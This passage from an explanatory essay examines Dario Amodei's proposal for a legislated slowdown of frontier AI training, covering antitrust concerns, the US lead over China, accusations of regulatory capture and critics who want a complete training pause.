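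A company can lawfully slow down alone, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is reasonable for evaluators and safety tests, but a joint ceiling on capability would more obviously restrict competition. Amodei's proposal avoids much of this antitrust problem by asking Congress to set the rules, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also address his worry, reported in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

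An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and President Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules by warning that China could catch up. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, American developers with a six-month lead could take four six-week delays and still be ahead. With a one-year lead, they could take eight. Amodei wants to protect the lead by stopping shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and preventing the theft of models. This would give American companies more time to be careful. But the Chinese government could well regard these measures as a provocation and so be less willing to accept the speed limit that Amodei also hopes to negotiate.

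Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. UA.News reports that the accusation resurfaced in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. Anthropic's shares also began trading on the stock market 11 days before Amodei's second essay. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is taking place openly and much of the public distrusts the industry.

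The charge is more convincing for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would first affect the leading companies, including his own. Licensed testing and mandatory audits would cost large companies relatively little and could keep smaller ones out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raises this objection and also says that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

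Some critics think the companies have slowed down far too little. Thezvi thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do so, and that its safety standard would be inadequate even if every rival adopted it. Davidmanheim would first have developers stop all training until they agree on rules. A complete stop would be a clearer limit than any ceiling, because any training run would break it. It would also demand the most from the companies that are ahead. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.
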